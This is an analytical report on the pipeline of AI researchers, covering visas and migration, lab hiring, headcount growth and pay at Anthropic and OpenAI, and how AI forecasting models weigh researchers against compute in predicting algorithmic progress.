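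Student visas will probably matter more in the long run, because most new doctoral students come from abroad. The 15% fall in international graduate enrolment in autumn 2026 will reduce the number of new researchers with master's degrees from about 2028 and with doctorates from about 2032. Interface cites much larger drops in student arrivals in 2025, of 46% from India and 26% from China. Arrival figures include current students returning from trips home, so they can fall sharply when students think travel is too risky, even if enrolment changes little. Some of the missing students went to other countries. Indian enrolment in Germany, for example, rose by nearly 20%.

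### China's researchers

Neither Zeki nor Revelio covers China well, so most of the evidence about Chinese researchers comes from studies that trace individuals. The most closely watched case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on the company's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever worked or studied at an American institution. Stricter American visa rules would have done little to stop DeepSeek from hiring most of its staff. The study shows that a team trained mostly in China can build a model close to the frontier, though one company can't represent the whole country.

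China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers also grew, from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. This growth could come from students who stay in China, researchers who return, or both.

The evidence on returnees is mixed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions. If the others left at a steady pace, the loss was only about 2% a year, over a period that included a pandemic and worsening relations between the US and Chinese governments.

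Interface, by contrast, reports that people with a first degree from China fell from 10.6% to 7.7% of the American AI workforce in a single year, and links the drop to tighter American conditions and Beijing's efforts to bring talent home. A drop that large is hard to believe. It would mean that more than a quarter of the Chinese-trained members left within a year if the workforce stayed the same size, or that the whole workforce grew by 38% if none of them left.

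The share also fell by 27% in France and 29% in Singapore, close to the 27% drop in the United States. A change in the data's coverage of Chinese graduates would explain these similar drops more easily than a simultaneous exodus from all three countries would. Carnegie's count is much smaller and covers only leading researchers, but its result is more convincing because it tracks named people.

Carnegie's figures don't rule out a larger change among younger people, because a student who would once have gone to California for a doctorate and now stays in Beijing doesn't count as a departure. Departures among scientists of Chinese descent rose after the American government launched its China Initiative in 2018. Interface puts the rise at 75%, but that figure covers all sciences, and the starting point is unstated and possibly low.

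### Who leads, and how fast the world advances

When a researcher moves from the United States to China, the United States has one fewer researcher and China has one more, so the gap between them changes by two while the world's total stays the same. Migration can therefore change which country leads without changing how fast AI improves. According to Lynch, Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead of its closest Chinese rival in March 2026, so a modest shift in talent might affect which country leads.

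Migration changes global progress only if people do more or less research after moving. If a researcher would produce p₁ in one country and p₂ in another, moving n such researchers from the first to the second changes world output by n × (p₂ − p₁). To predict global progress, a forecaster therefore needs an estimate of p₂ − p₁ as well as the number of migrants.

Patents give a rough measure of how moving affects an inventor's output. In *The Global Race for Talent*, Marta Prato (2025) found that inventors who moved between Europe and the United States produced about a third more patents per year after moving. Their former collaborators at home also patented more, so the country that lost an inventor recovered some of the loss. These inventors worked in many fields, not only AI, and some may have moved just as their careers were taking off, which would make the gain from moving look too large.

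Taken at face value, a one-third gain means that a person who stays at home produces 25% less than if they had moved. The five-year shortfall of 17,900 arrivals would then reduce the world's research by as much as losing about 4,500 people, or 0.7% of the 658,000 whom Zeki tracks. With the earlier estimate that 10% more researchers yield about 8% more output, research output would fall by about 0.5%. Including China's researchers in the total would make both percentages smaller. The same shortfall equals 8% of the American pool, so the loss to the United States is proportionally about twelve times as large as the loss to the world.

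The difference in productivity could be larger in AI than in other fields, because AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. Someone who moves to a place with little computing power may have to run far fewer experiments. But a researcher can use a distant data centre, as an Alphabet employee in India does, and a country that attracts talent may build more data centres.

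Averages also hide the importance of a few people. The most capable AI system at any moment comes from one lab, and its progress depends on that lab's staff and compute. If a hundred leading researchers moved from one frontier lab to ten smaller rivals in other countries, the total number of researchers in the world would stay the same, but the best system might improve more slowly.

The world loses more research when a visa refusal ends a research career than when it moves that career to another country. Suppose American universities admit 500 fewer foreign doctoral students a year. If 400 of them train elsewhere and are each 25% less productive, the world loses the equivalent of 100 researchers a year. If the other 100 give up research for ordinary programming jobs, the world loses another 100. The fifth who give up research account for half of the total loss, none of which would appear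 in research output until about six years after the refusals.

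## Hiring: how AI companies grow faster than universities train

AI companies can hire people who have already trained, so their staff can grow much faster than the supply of doctorates. The 63 American and Canadian computing departments that the Computing Research Association follows increased the number of doctorates they award each year by about 8.5% a year between 2020 and 2025. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the start of 2025 to about 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), an article on Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic added about 4,360 people in those 21 months, nearly as many as the roughly 4,500 computing doctorates that American universities award in the same time at their 2024 rate.

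### Growth rates and why they differ

Staff numbers are reported at irregular dates, so analysts convert them to growth per year. Anthropic's staff grew 5.6 times in 1.75 years, or about 2.7 times a year (5.6 raised to the power 1/1.75). The table applies the same method to other periods. The 2023 figures come from The Information, a technology news outlet. The figure of 52 OpenAI employees in 2016 comes from a tax form in Epoch AI's database, and the figures of 4,500 and 8,000 come from press reports of OpenAI's hiring plan for 2026.

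| Company | Period | Staff | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End of 2016 to start of 2026 | 52 to 4,500 | 1.6 times |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 to start of 2026 | 770 to 4,500 | 2.3 times |
| OpenAI | 2026 (plan) | 4,500 to 8,000 | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic | 2023 | 85 to 300 | 3.5 times |
| Anthropic | 2024 | 300 to 940 | 3.1 times |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 2.7 times |

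Some analyses put OpenAI's growth at 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, and another puts it at about 2.3 times. The choice of starting year alone can explain the difference, because OpenAI grew slowly until 2023 and quickly afterwards. The higher estimate is sometimes given as 0.85, the natural logarithm of about 2.3, which can be misread as growth of 85% a year, or 1.85 times.

OpenAI's planned growth rate for 2026 also depends on when it had 4,500 people. The figure of 1.8 times assumes it had that many at the start of the year. If it had that many at the end of March, reaching 8,000 by December would require growing at a rate of more than 2 times a year.

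Anthropic's headcount has grown by an average factor of almost exactly 3 per year since the start of 2023, but the growth rate has fallen in each period. Extending the average will give too high a forecast if the slowdown continues.

Commercial workforce data from Revelio Labs show Anthropic's headcount growth speeding up, from 84% in the year to the end of 2024 to 146% in the year to mid-2026, while the company's own figures and the press reports show it slowing. The trends differ because Revelio's early counts are too high and its recent ones are not. Its *How many employees does Anthropic have?* lists 1,341 people at the end of 2024, 43% more than the company's own figure, but its count of 4,747 for the second quarter of 2026 looks consistent with the filing. Databases of this kind rely heavily on online profiles, which may include contractors and people who have left.

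The errors can be much larger. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* lists 464 people in December 2025, about a tenth of OpenAI's reported staff. Most of the company's employees presumably appear under another company name.

Epoch AI takes its staff counts from company statements and press reports rather than commercial databases, and gives each a confidence rating. By November 2026 it had 51 counts, 16 of them for a single division of a company, such as Google DeepMind. Staff counts tend to be reported later than revenue, so to estimate revenue per employee, Epoch AI assumes that staff kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. This is reasonable for its purpose, but a trend fitted to the extrapolated counts will partly reflect that assumption.

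### Which hires add researchers to the world

A hire adds to the world's stock of AI researchers only if the person would not otherwise have done AI research. Software engineers and physicists who retrain usually meet this condition, although retraining physicists leaves fewer people working in physics. Hiring from a rival lab does not increase the total, and hiring new AI PhD graduates increases it only slightly, since most of them would have found research work elsewhere.

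Suppose a lab doubles from 500 to 1,000 researchers. It hires 150 from rival labs, 100 from AI teams at other technology firms, 100 straight from doctorates and 50 from university posts, and it retrains 100 physicists and software engineers. Of the 500 researchers the lab gains, only about 100, the ones it retrained, are new to the field. If there were 50,000 AI researchers worldwide, that would be an increase of 0.2%.

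If universities didn't replace the 50 professors, they would produce about 22 fewer doctorates a year, based on the median department's 0.45 doctorates a year per professor. That could even reduce the stock later. The loss has probably been small so far, since only 7.5% of the professors who left American computing departments in 2025 went to industry.

The visible competition between labs mostly moves existing staff from one lab to another. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the investment firm SignalFire showing that engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI among that year's recruits, along with Meta's former head of data centre construction, who would count towards Anthropic's staff but not its researchers.

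Like migration, moving between labs can raise researchers' output if they have more computing power in the new job, but it can also waste their time. Fortune described rivals holding on to staff with strict noncompete agreements, which stop people from joining a competitor for a set period. If 200 of 2,000 researchers changed labs in a year and each had to wait six months, the field would lose 100 years of work, or 5% of its yearly total. Californian law voids most such agreements, so they mainly affect people employed elsewhere, such as Google DeepMind's staff in London.

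Labs also increasingly prefer experienced people. Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that junior roles make up a shrinking share of technical hiring. The share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese news article on the study. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers said they had hired fewer people because they used AI.

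The number of juniors hired has fallen much less than their share of hires. By Revelio's counts, Anthropic added about 270 people in the first quarter of 2025 and about 750 in the second quarter of 2026, nearly three times as many. If technical staff made up the same proportion of additions in both quarters, Anthropic hired about as many technical juniors as before. But a company that grows this fast without increasing the number of beginners it hires draws most of its growth from people trained elsewhere.

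Labs can grow this fast because they are small relative to the pool they hire from. Anthropic's entire staff equals about 1% of the 519,000 people whom Rathinam and Kinoshita estimate build or deploy AI in the United States. If Anthropic kept growing 2.7-fold a year, it would employ about 280,000 people by autumn 2030, more than half of that pool. Its growth must slow well before then, unless it hires mostly outside AI development or outside the United States.

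### Total staff and research staff

Much of this growth is outside research. In the March 2026 job postings that Denain and Hutcheson studied, research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, far less than sales. Some of the sales roles are technical. Over the previous year, the share of roles for people who help customers adopt AI rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Many of these people have "engineer" in their job title, so counting by title could wrongly include them among the people who build AI systems.

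The research shares also represent few jobs. Denain and Hutcheson report 21 openings in OpenAI's chip programme, or 3% of the company's listed roles. That implies about 700 openings in total, about 50 of them in research.

If 40% of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 were researchers, and 12% of the 4,360 people added since then were, research staff would have grown from about 380 to 900. That is a factor of 1.6 a year, compared with 2.7 for total staff. If researchers were instead 25% of the additions, the factor would be 2.2. The 40% is invented, but research staff grow more slowly than total staff whenever researchers are a smaller share of new staff than of existing staff.

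The 12% is a weak guide to who joined. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single advertisement can lead to one hire, ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings may be large already or may not exist yet. Postings probably understate research hiring, because companies approach well-known researchers directly and the most sought-after recruits may never answer an advertisement.

Old advertisements add to the uncertainty. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a small job-tracking service, counted 749 open roles at OpenAI in August 2026. The oldest, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years, and one for an alignment researcher had been open for two. FirstIn suggests that a role stays open for months because the standard is high, the pay is poor or nobody accepts. A lab might also leave one advertisement up for years because it hires alignment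 researchers continuously, in which case an old posting would represent many hires.

Hiring figures also depend on how jobs are classified. A lab hiring someone to build simulated tasks for training models may call the person a researcher or an engineer. In May 2026 *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an online tracker of 3,156 job descriptions, classed 9% of OpenAI's openings as hardware or chips, three times Denain and Hutcheson's figure for the chip programme two months earlier. OpenAI may have expanded its hardware hiring that quickly, but the tracker's category is also wider. The two sources' figures for sales are close, at 29% and 28%, probably because sales jobs are easier to recognise.

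Google DeepMind's postings are hard to compare with either company's, because Google's existing sales organisation sells its models.

A fast-growing company also has many newcomers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months. Growth alone could explain such a short tenure. A company that grows 2.7-fold a year doubles in about eight months, so half of its staff would have been there for less time than that even if nobody ever left.

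### What higher pay buys

When research budgets rise faster than the number of researchers, part of the extra money goes to higher pay. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of scientists responds little to pay in the short run. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee used survey data on wages and found that American government research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that estimates which ignore this may overstate the effect of research policy by 30% to 50%.

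The size of the effect depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. The salary budget is pay times the number of researchers, so if the elasticity is *e*, a 1% increase in the budget raises pay by 1/(1+*e*)% and the number of researchers by *e*/(1+*e*)%. The table shows the effect of doubling the budget.

| Supply elasticity | Pay | Number of researchers |
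|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 times | unchanged |
| 0.25 | 1.74 times | 1.15 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
| 4 | 1.15 times | 1.74 times |

A company acting alone faces a highly elastic supply of labor, because a modest pay rise attracts people from its rivals. If every lab raises its budget at once, the offers largely cancel out, and hiring depends on the worldwide supply, which is inelastic until new people finish training.

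According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, about 5.9 times the figure a year earlier. Over the same twelve months, its staff grew about 2.5 times by Revelio's counts, or about 3 times if Anthropic's statement that it tripled in a year applies to this period. The cost per employee therefore rose 2.0 to 2.4 times, which implies a labor supply elasticity of roughly 1 to 1.6. That is low for a single employer that can hire from all the others, and it suggests that rivals were raising their offers too.

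A large weakness of the test is that stock-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the $2.6 billion increase, and the cost of paying people in shares can jump with a company's valuation even when nobody is bidding for its staff. On the other hand, Anthropic was hiring many salespeople, who usually receive fewer shares than researchers. This would have held down the average, so researchers' pay may have risen by more. Either way, measuring Anthropic's research labour by its spending on staff would have shown growth of 5.9 times, when headcount grew by 3 times at most.

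Individual offers can be far above the average. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed his account of how common such sums were. Competition also affects ordinary applicants. Aline Lerner, whose company sells interview coaching, told Fortune (2026) that it makes sense to spend a few thousand dollars on preparation when the salary may rise by $200,000. Coaching can change who gets a job, but it doesn't increase the number of people in the field.

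Labs can afford such offers because researchers direct the use of computing, which costs even more. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost three times its personnel bill. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the third-quarter figure at nearly $10 billion and finds that Anthropic's computing costs grow fourfold a year. At that rate of spending, one person's idea that made all of this computing 1% more productive would be worth about $400 million a year. Spending this much on computing makes employers less sensitive to the price of a leading researcher, so a shortage of researchers raises pay by more.

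Pay has not risen for everyone with a relevant degree. The planned pay of new computer science doctorates has fallen to about $122,000 a year, while *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the company's cost per worker at $107,000 a month. Anthropic's figure covers all staff and includes shares, so it isn't a starting salary. But labs would not need to bid so much for people already in the industry if any new doctorate could do the work.

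The scarce skill is probably training very large models, which people learn mostly at the few companies that do it. If so, admitting more doctoral students would do little to lower researchers' pay at frontier labs, even after five or six years, unless the labs hired and trained more beginners.

Very high pay can eventually reduce the number of people who want to work. Fortune reports that roughly 400 current and former SpaceX employees had stakes worth more than $100 million after the company listed its shares. Some AI researchers could also no longer need a salary if their employers list. If 50 of a lab's 500 researchers retired on their shares, the lab could replace them within weeks by hiring from its rivals, but the field would have 50 fewer experienced people.

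## How forecasting models turn researchers into progress

Forecasters convert growth in research staff into AI progress with an equation that economists wrote for another purpose. Charles Jones published the original in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity across a whole economy. Applied to AI, it usually reads:

*dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · F(L, K)^λ*

A is algorithmic efficiency. If A rises from 1 to 3, a developer needs a third as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. The term dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the number of researchers, K is the compute they use for experiments, and F combines the two into one quantity, research effort. The constant θ sets the units.

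The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. With β at 0, a fixed research effort would raise A by the same percentage every year, whereas with β at 1 it would add the same amount every year. In the second case, A might double from 1 to 2 in one year, for example, and then rise by only 50%, from 2 to 3, in the next. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or waiting for each other's results. If λ is 0.5, doubling the research effort produces only 1.41 times as much improvement.

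### The steady state

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

*g_A = θ · F^λ / A^β*

The growth rate g_A settles down over time. If F^λ grows faster than A^β, g_A rises, which makes A^β grow faster until both grow at the same rate, so β·g_A = λ·g_F.

Forecasters often give F the Cobb-Douglas form, K^ε · L^(1−ε), in which 1% more compute raises research effort by ε% and 1% more researchers raise it by (1−ε)%. Research effort then grows at ε·g_K + (1−ε)·g_L, and the steady state is:

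*g_A = (λ/β) · [ε·g_K + (1−ε)·g_L]*

The formula includes how fast compute and staff grow, but not how large they are. If a lab with 5,000 researchers and a lab with 500 expand at the same pace, their algorithms improve at the same pace in the long run, although the larger lab's algorithms will be better at any given time.

### Labour's share of algorithmic progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes its labour figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who applied this formula to OpenAI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grew 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold and its algorithmic efficiency threefold (annual growth of 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1 in natural logarithms).

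Ho and Whitfill estimated ε from OpenAI's budget. A company that spends its research money well will shift it between compute and people until the last dollar buys as much research either way. With a Cobb-Douglas F, that happens when compute's share of the budget equals ε. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute's share was 59%. When Ho and Whitfill counted only research staff, included pay in shares and used a wider definition of research, the share was about 75%. They set ε to the average of the two, 0.67.

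| Input | Growth per year (log) | Weight | Contribution to research effort | Contribution to algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.30 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Researchers | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Total | | | 1.15 | 1.10 |

Researchers supply about a quarter of algorithmic progress (0.28 of the 1.15). On these figures, a lab that kept expanding its compute but stopped adding staff would eventually improve its algorithms 2.3-fold a year instead of threefold.

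Ho and Whitfill had no separate measurement of λ/β, so they solved for the value that makes the two sides agree, 1.10/1.15, or about 0.96. The last column therefore does not test the model, and any error in the inputs ends up in that ratio.

The estimate that researchers supply a quarter of the progress also depends on the inputs. If compute's share of the budget is 59%, they supply 31%, and if it is 75%, they supply 18%. The staff growth figure is even less certain, because it includes sales teams and depends on the starting year. If research staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, they would supply 15% of the progress.

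Researchers matter even less for the ability of the finished model, which also depends on training compute. If training compute grows at the same 1.3 a year, researchers account for about 11% of the growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

A single round of hiring has a lasting but limited effect. If OpenAI doubled its staff overnight and then returned to its old growth rate, algorithmic progress would speed up at first, then slow to its old pace as the easier ideas ran out. OpenAI's algorithms would end up about 24% more efficient than otherwise, a lead of just over two months at the current pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that such adjustments have a half-life of months, because the inputs are growing so quickly.

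### Can compute replace researchers?

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that compute can replace researchers to a moderate and unchanging degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious lab raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. In the Cobb-Douglas form σ is always 1. A more general form allows any constant value:

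*F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

The weight γ sets the importance of compute. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a lab with plenty of compute can get by with few people. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits research.

Suppose a lab's compute rises 16-fold while its research staff doubles, with both inputs starting at 1 and γ at 0.5. The table shows the resulting research effort and how much 10% more researchers would then add to it.

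| σ | Research effort (start = 1) | Gain from 10% more researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 2.0 | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 8.8% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 5.7 | 4.9% |
| 2.58 | 7.7 | 2.2% |

The same growth in compute can therefore make extra researchers nearly irrelevant or make the number of researchers the main limit on progress. This literature relies on only one published study for estimates of σ at AI labs, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), and its two estimates support opposite conclusions.

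Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, pay, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated that when staff became 1% more expensive relative to compute, labs used about 2.58% more compute per employee. By this estimate, compute replaces researchers easily. As compute became cheaper, labs bought so much more of it that the share of research costs going to people fell.

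But an algorithm that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so labs have to run some tests near the size of their largest models, which keeps growing. For their alternative estimate, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than pay. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that experiments and researchers are perfect complements.

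If the estimate of 2.58 is right and compute keeps growing faster than staff, research effort will eventually grow at the pace of compute, and a shortage of researchers will matter less each year.

In the other estimate, the input that matters is the number of experiments, which doesn't rise just because compute does. If a lab quadruples both its research compute and the size of its training runs, it can run the same number of full-size experiments as before. If its staff doubled over the same period, experiments would be the scarce input and the new researchers would add almost nothing. Researchers would become the bottleneck, as in the top rows of the table, only if research compute grew much faster than the size of training runs.

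The data aren't good enough to show which estimate is better. Whitfill and Wu couldn't separate researchers from other staff, and they estimated much of the pay data from job postings and salary websites. Their coarsest assumption, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, was that every lab spent a third as much compute on research as on training in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI has since found that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one to three.

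The value of σ also determines what happens if AI systems become able to replace researchers. Better algorithms would let more copies of the AI researcher run on the same compute, and Whitfill and Wu worked out when this would make algorithmic progress accelerate. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β. In the Cobb-Douglas case, λ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed β. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible. Ho and Whitfill's λ/β of 0.96 is just under the ratio of 1 that the first condition requires. Multiplied by labour's weight of 0.33, it is 0.32, far too low for the second.

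Elasticities also apply within a single researcher's job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated how much AI had raised researchers' productivity, using Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half their time and AI helped with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas form makes each researcher 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. The result is nearly the same for any σ between 0.5 and 2. Kwa also argues that σ between coding and other research work is at least 0.5, since a lower value would mean AI had made coding more than 23 times as fast and staff now spent less than 17% of their time on it. The estimate would drop to about 2 if AI-written code is as verbose as it was in an earlier METR experiment.

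### How forecasting models set the number of researchers

None of the main forecasting models contains the kind of talent pipeline that the stock-and-flow equation describes. The modellers either leave researchers out or specify in advance how the number of researchers changes over time.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves researchers out of its main model because compute for experiments may be the primary bottleneck and because leaving them out simplifies the math. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. If its compute follows those projections, AI would first complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend suggests.

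An appendix adds researchers, giving this formula for the growth of task length, up to a constant:

*[1 + (λ/β)(1−α)] · g_K + (λ/β) · α · g_L*

The 1 stands for training compute, which improves models directly, and α is the exponent on labour. The appendix sets α at 0.67 and cites Ho and Whitfill, but 0.67 is their figure for compute. Their figure for labour is 0.33. The next table shows the loss from halving compute growth for both values. The paper plots compute growth without giving a number. The line has nearly the same slope as the one for task length, which doubled every seven months, so the calculation uses a growth rate of 1.2 a year.

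| Exponent on labour | Staff growth per year | Loss of growth in task length when compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (main model) | any | 50% |
| 0.67 (as in the appendix) | 1.6-fold | 42% |
| 0.33 (as in Ho and Whitfill) | 1.6-fold | 47% |
| 0.33 (as in Ho and Whitfill) | 2.3-fold | 44% |

The appendix's figure of about 45% is between these results, so the error doesn't change its conclusion. Hiring makes little difference partly because the term for training compute doesn't include people.

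The appendix also notes that staff and compute growth may slow together, because the same investors pay for both. In that case, the simple model that leaves out researchers gives the right answer.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note also by Kwa, does include researchers. It predicts the automation fraction, f, the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do without people. Its equation for software efficiency, S, is:

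*dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)*

C is compute, and α and ζ are the exponents on labour and compute. People work only on the tasks AI can't yet do. If 100 researchers cover ten equally large tasks, each task has 10 people. Once AI takes over five tasks, each remaining task has 20, which is L/(1−f). The AI systems' own work doesn't appear because the note assumes they are always fast enough not to hold anything up.

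In the note, staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, doubles in 2030 and then grows more slowly. Kwa drew the other parameters at random from ranges he describes as educated guesses. The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the note's summary and mid-2032 in a later passage.

Kwa varied labour's share of the two exponents between 0.12 and 0.35 and found that it made little difference to the date. The share matters little because both inputs grow so fast, and labour grows fast mainly because of automation. By mid-2032 there would be about 11 times as many staff as in January 2026. If AI could do 37.5% of research tasks at the start, the middle of Kwa's range, raising f to 99% would multiply the number of people available for each remaining task by a further factor of more than 60.

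This result concerns the weight on labour, and the note uses only one path for the number of researchers. At the middle of the note's ranges, and leaving automation aside, the yearly doubling of staff before 2029 supplies about 18% of the growth in research effort. Once staff growth drops to 10% a year, it supplies about 4%. The note assumes this drop and doesn't derive it from enrolment, migration or other data on the supply of researchers.

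### The AI Futures Model

The METR note is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, published the full model in December 2025. The full model combines human coders with AI coders, then combines their output with experiment compute. In the model, labour and compute are slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.87.

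It is also the only one of these models in which researchers differ in quality. They vary in how well they choose experiments and interpret the results, a skill the model's documentation calls research taste. The experiments of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile are worth 3.7 times those of the median researcher in the original version, and about four times in the August 2026 settings. A lab that replaces average researchers with outstanding ones therefore speeds up even if its headcount stays the same.

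The number of human researchers is again an input. When the AI Futures Project launched the model, it listed recruiting pipelines among the limits that might slow AI progress, along with chip production, investment and energy. The project says human labour grows more slowly the further out the model projects. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expected growth in human labour to slow, and AI progress to slow with it, leaving aside the effects of automation.

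The AI Futures Project has brought its forecasts forward several times in 2026. The table shows each forecaster's median date for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The April figures come from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the August figures from its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

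| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo's date moved by about two years in this period, and none of the reasons the forecasters gave concerned the supply of researchers. In April they pointed to faster growth in task length and the success of coding agents. By August they had added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Halstead noted in August that the model's input series, which include human labour, had not changed since December.

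In the original model, the assumption about whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last matters far more than any assumption about staff. According to the METR note, changing that parameter alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The forecasts moved again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. The main reason for the change was a METR report on Anthropic, and how to interpret that report depends heavily on the exponents in the production function.

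### More researchers or faster researchers

Estimates of the weight on labour differ partly because they measure different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, distinguishes making every employee work faster (serial labour) from adding employees of the same quality (parallel labour). Ten times as many people contribute much less than the same people working ten times as fast, because some research steps must be done in sequence and people have to coordinate.

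| Source | Weight on labour | Kind of labour | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 0.55 (0.3 to 0.7 plausible) | serial | judgement |
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) | total staff cost | OpenAI's research budget |
| METR | 0.12 to 0.35 | headcount | judgement, drawing on other models |

These figures are closer than they look. The AI Futures Model treats doubling the number of coders as equal to making each one about 1.4 times as fast, an exponent of 0.5. Applying that exponent to Greenblatt's 0.55 gives about 0.28 for headcount, well within METR's range and near Ho and Whitfill's figure. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* is the outlier, with an estimate equivalent to a weight of about 0.8. Universities and visa offices can only add people, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for the talent pipeline.

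Estimates of how much AI assistance speeds up progress depend on the serial figure. Greenblatt assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and a third from larger training runs. If AI made every researcher four times as fast, algorithmic progress would be 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast, and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.3 instead, overall progress would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

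According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. On Greenblatt's assumptions, a speed-up of that size requires every researcher to work about 3.7 times as fast. With Ho and Whitfill's exponent of 0.33, it would be like having nearly nine times as many researchers.

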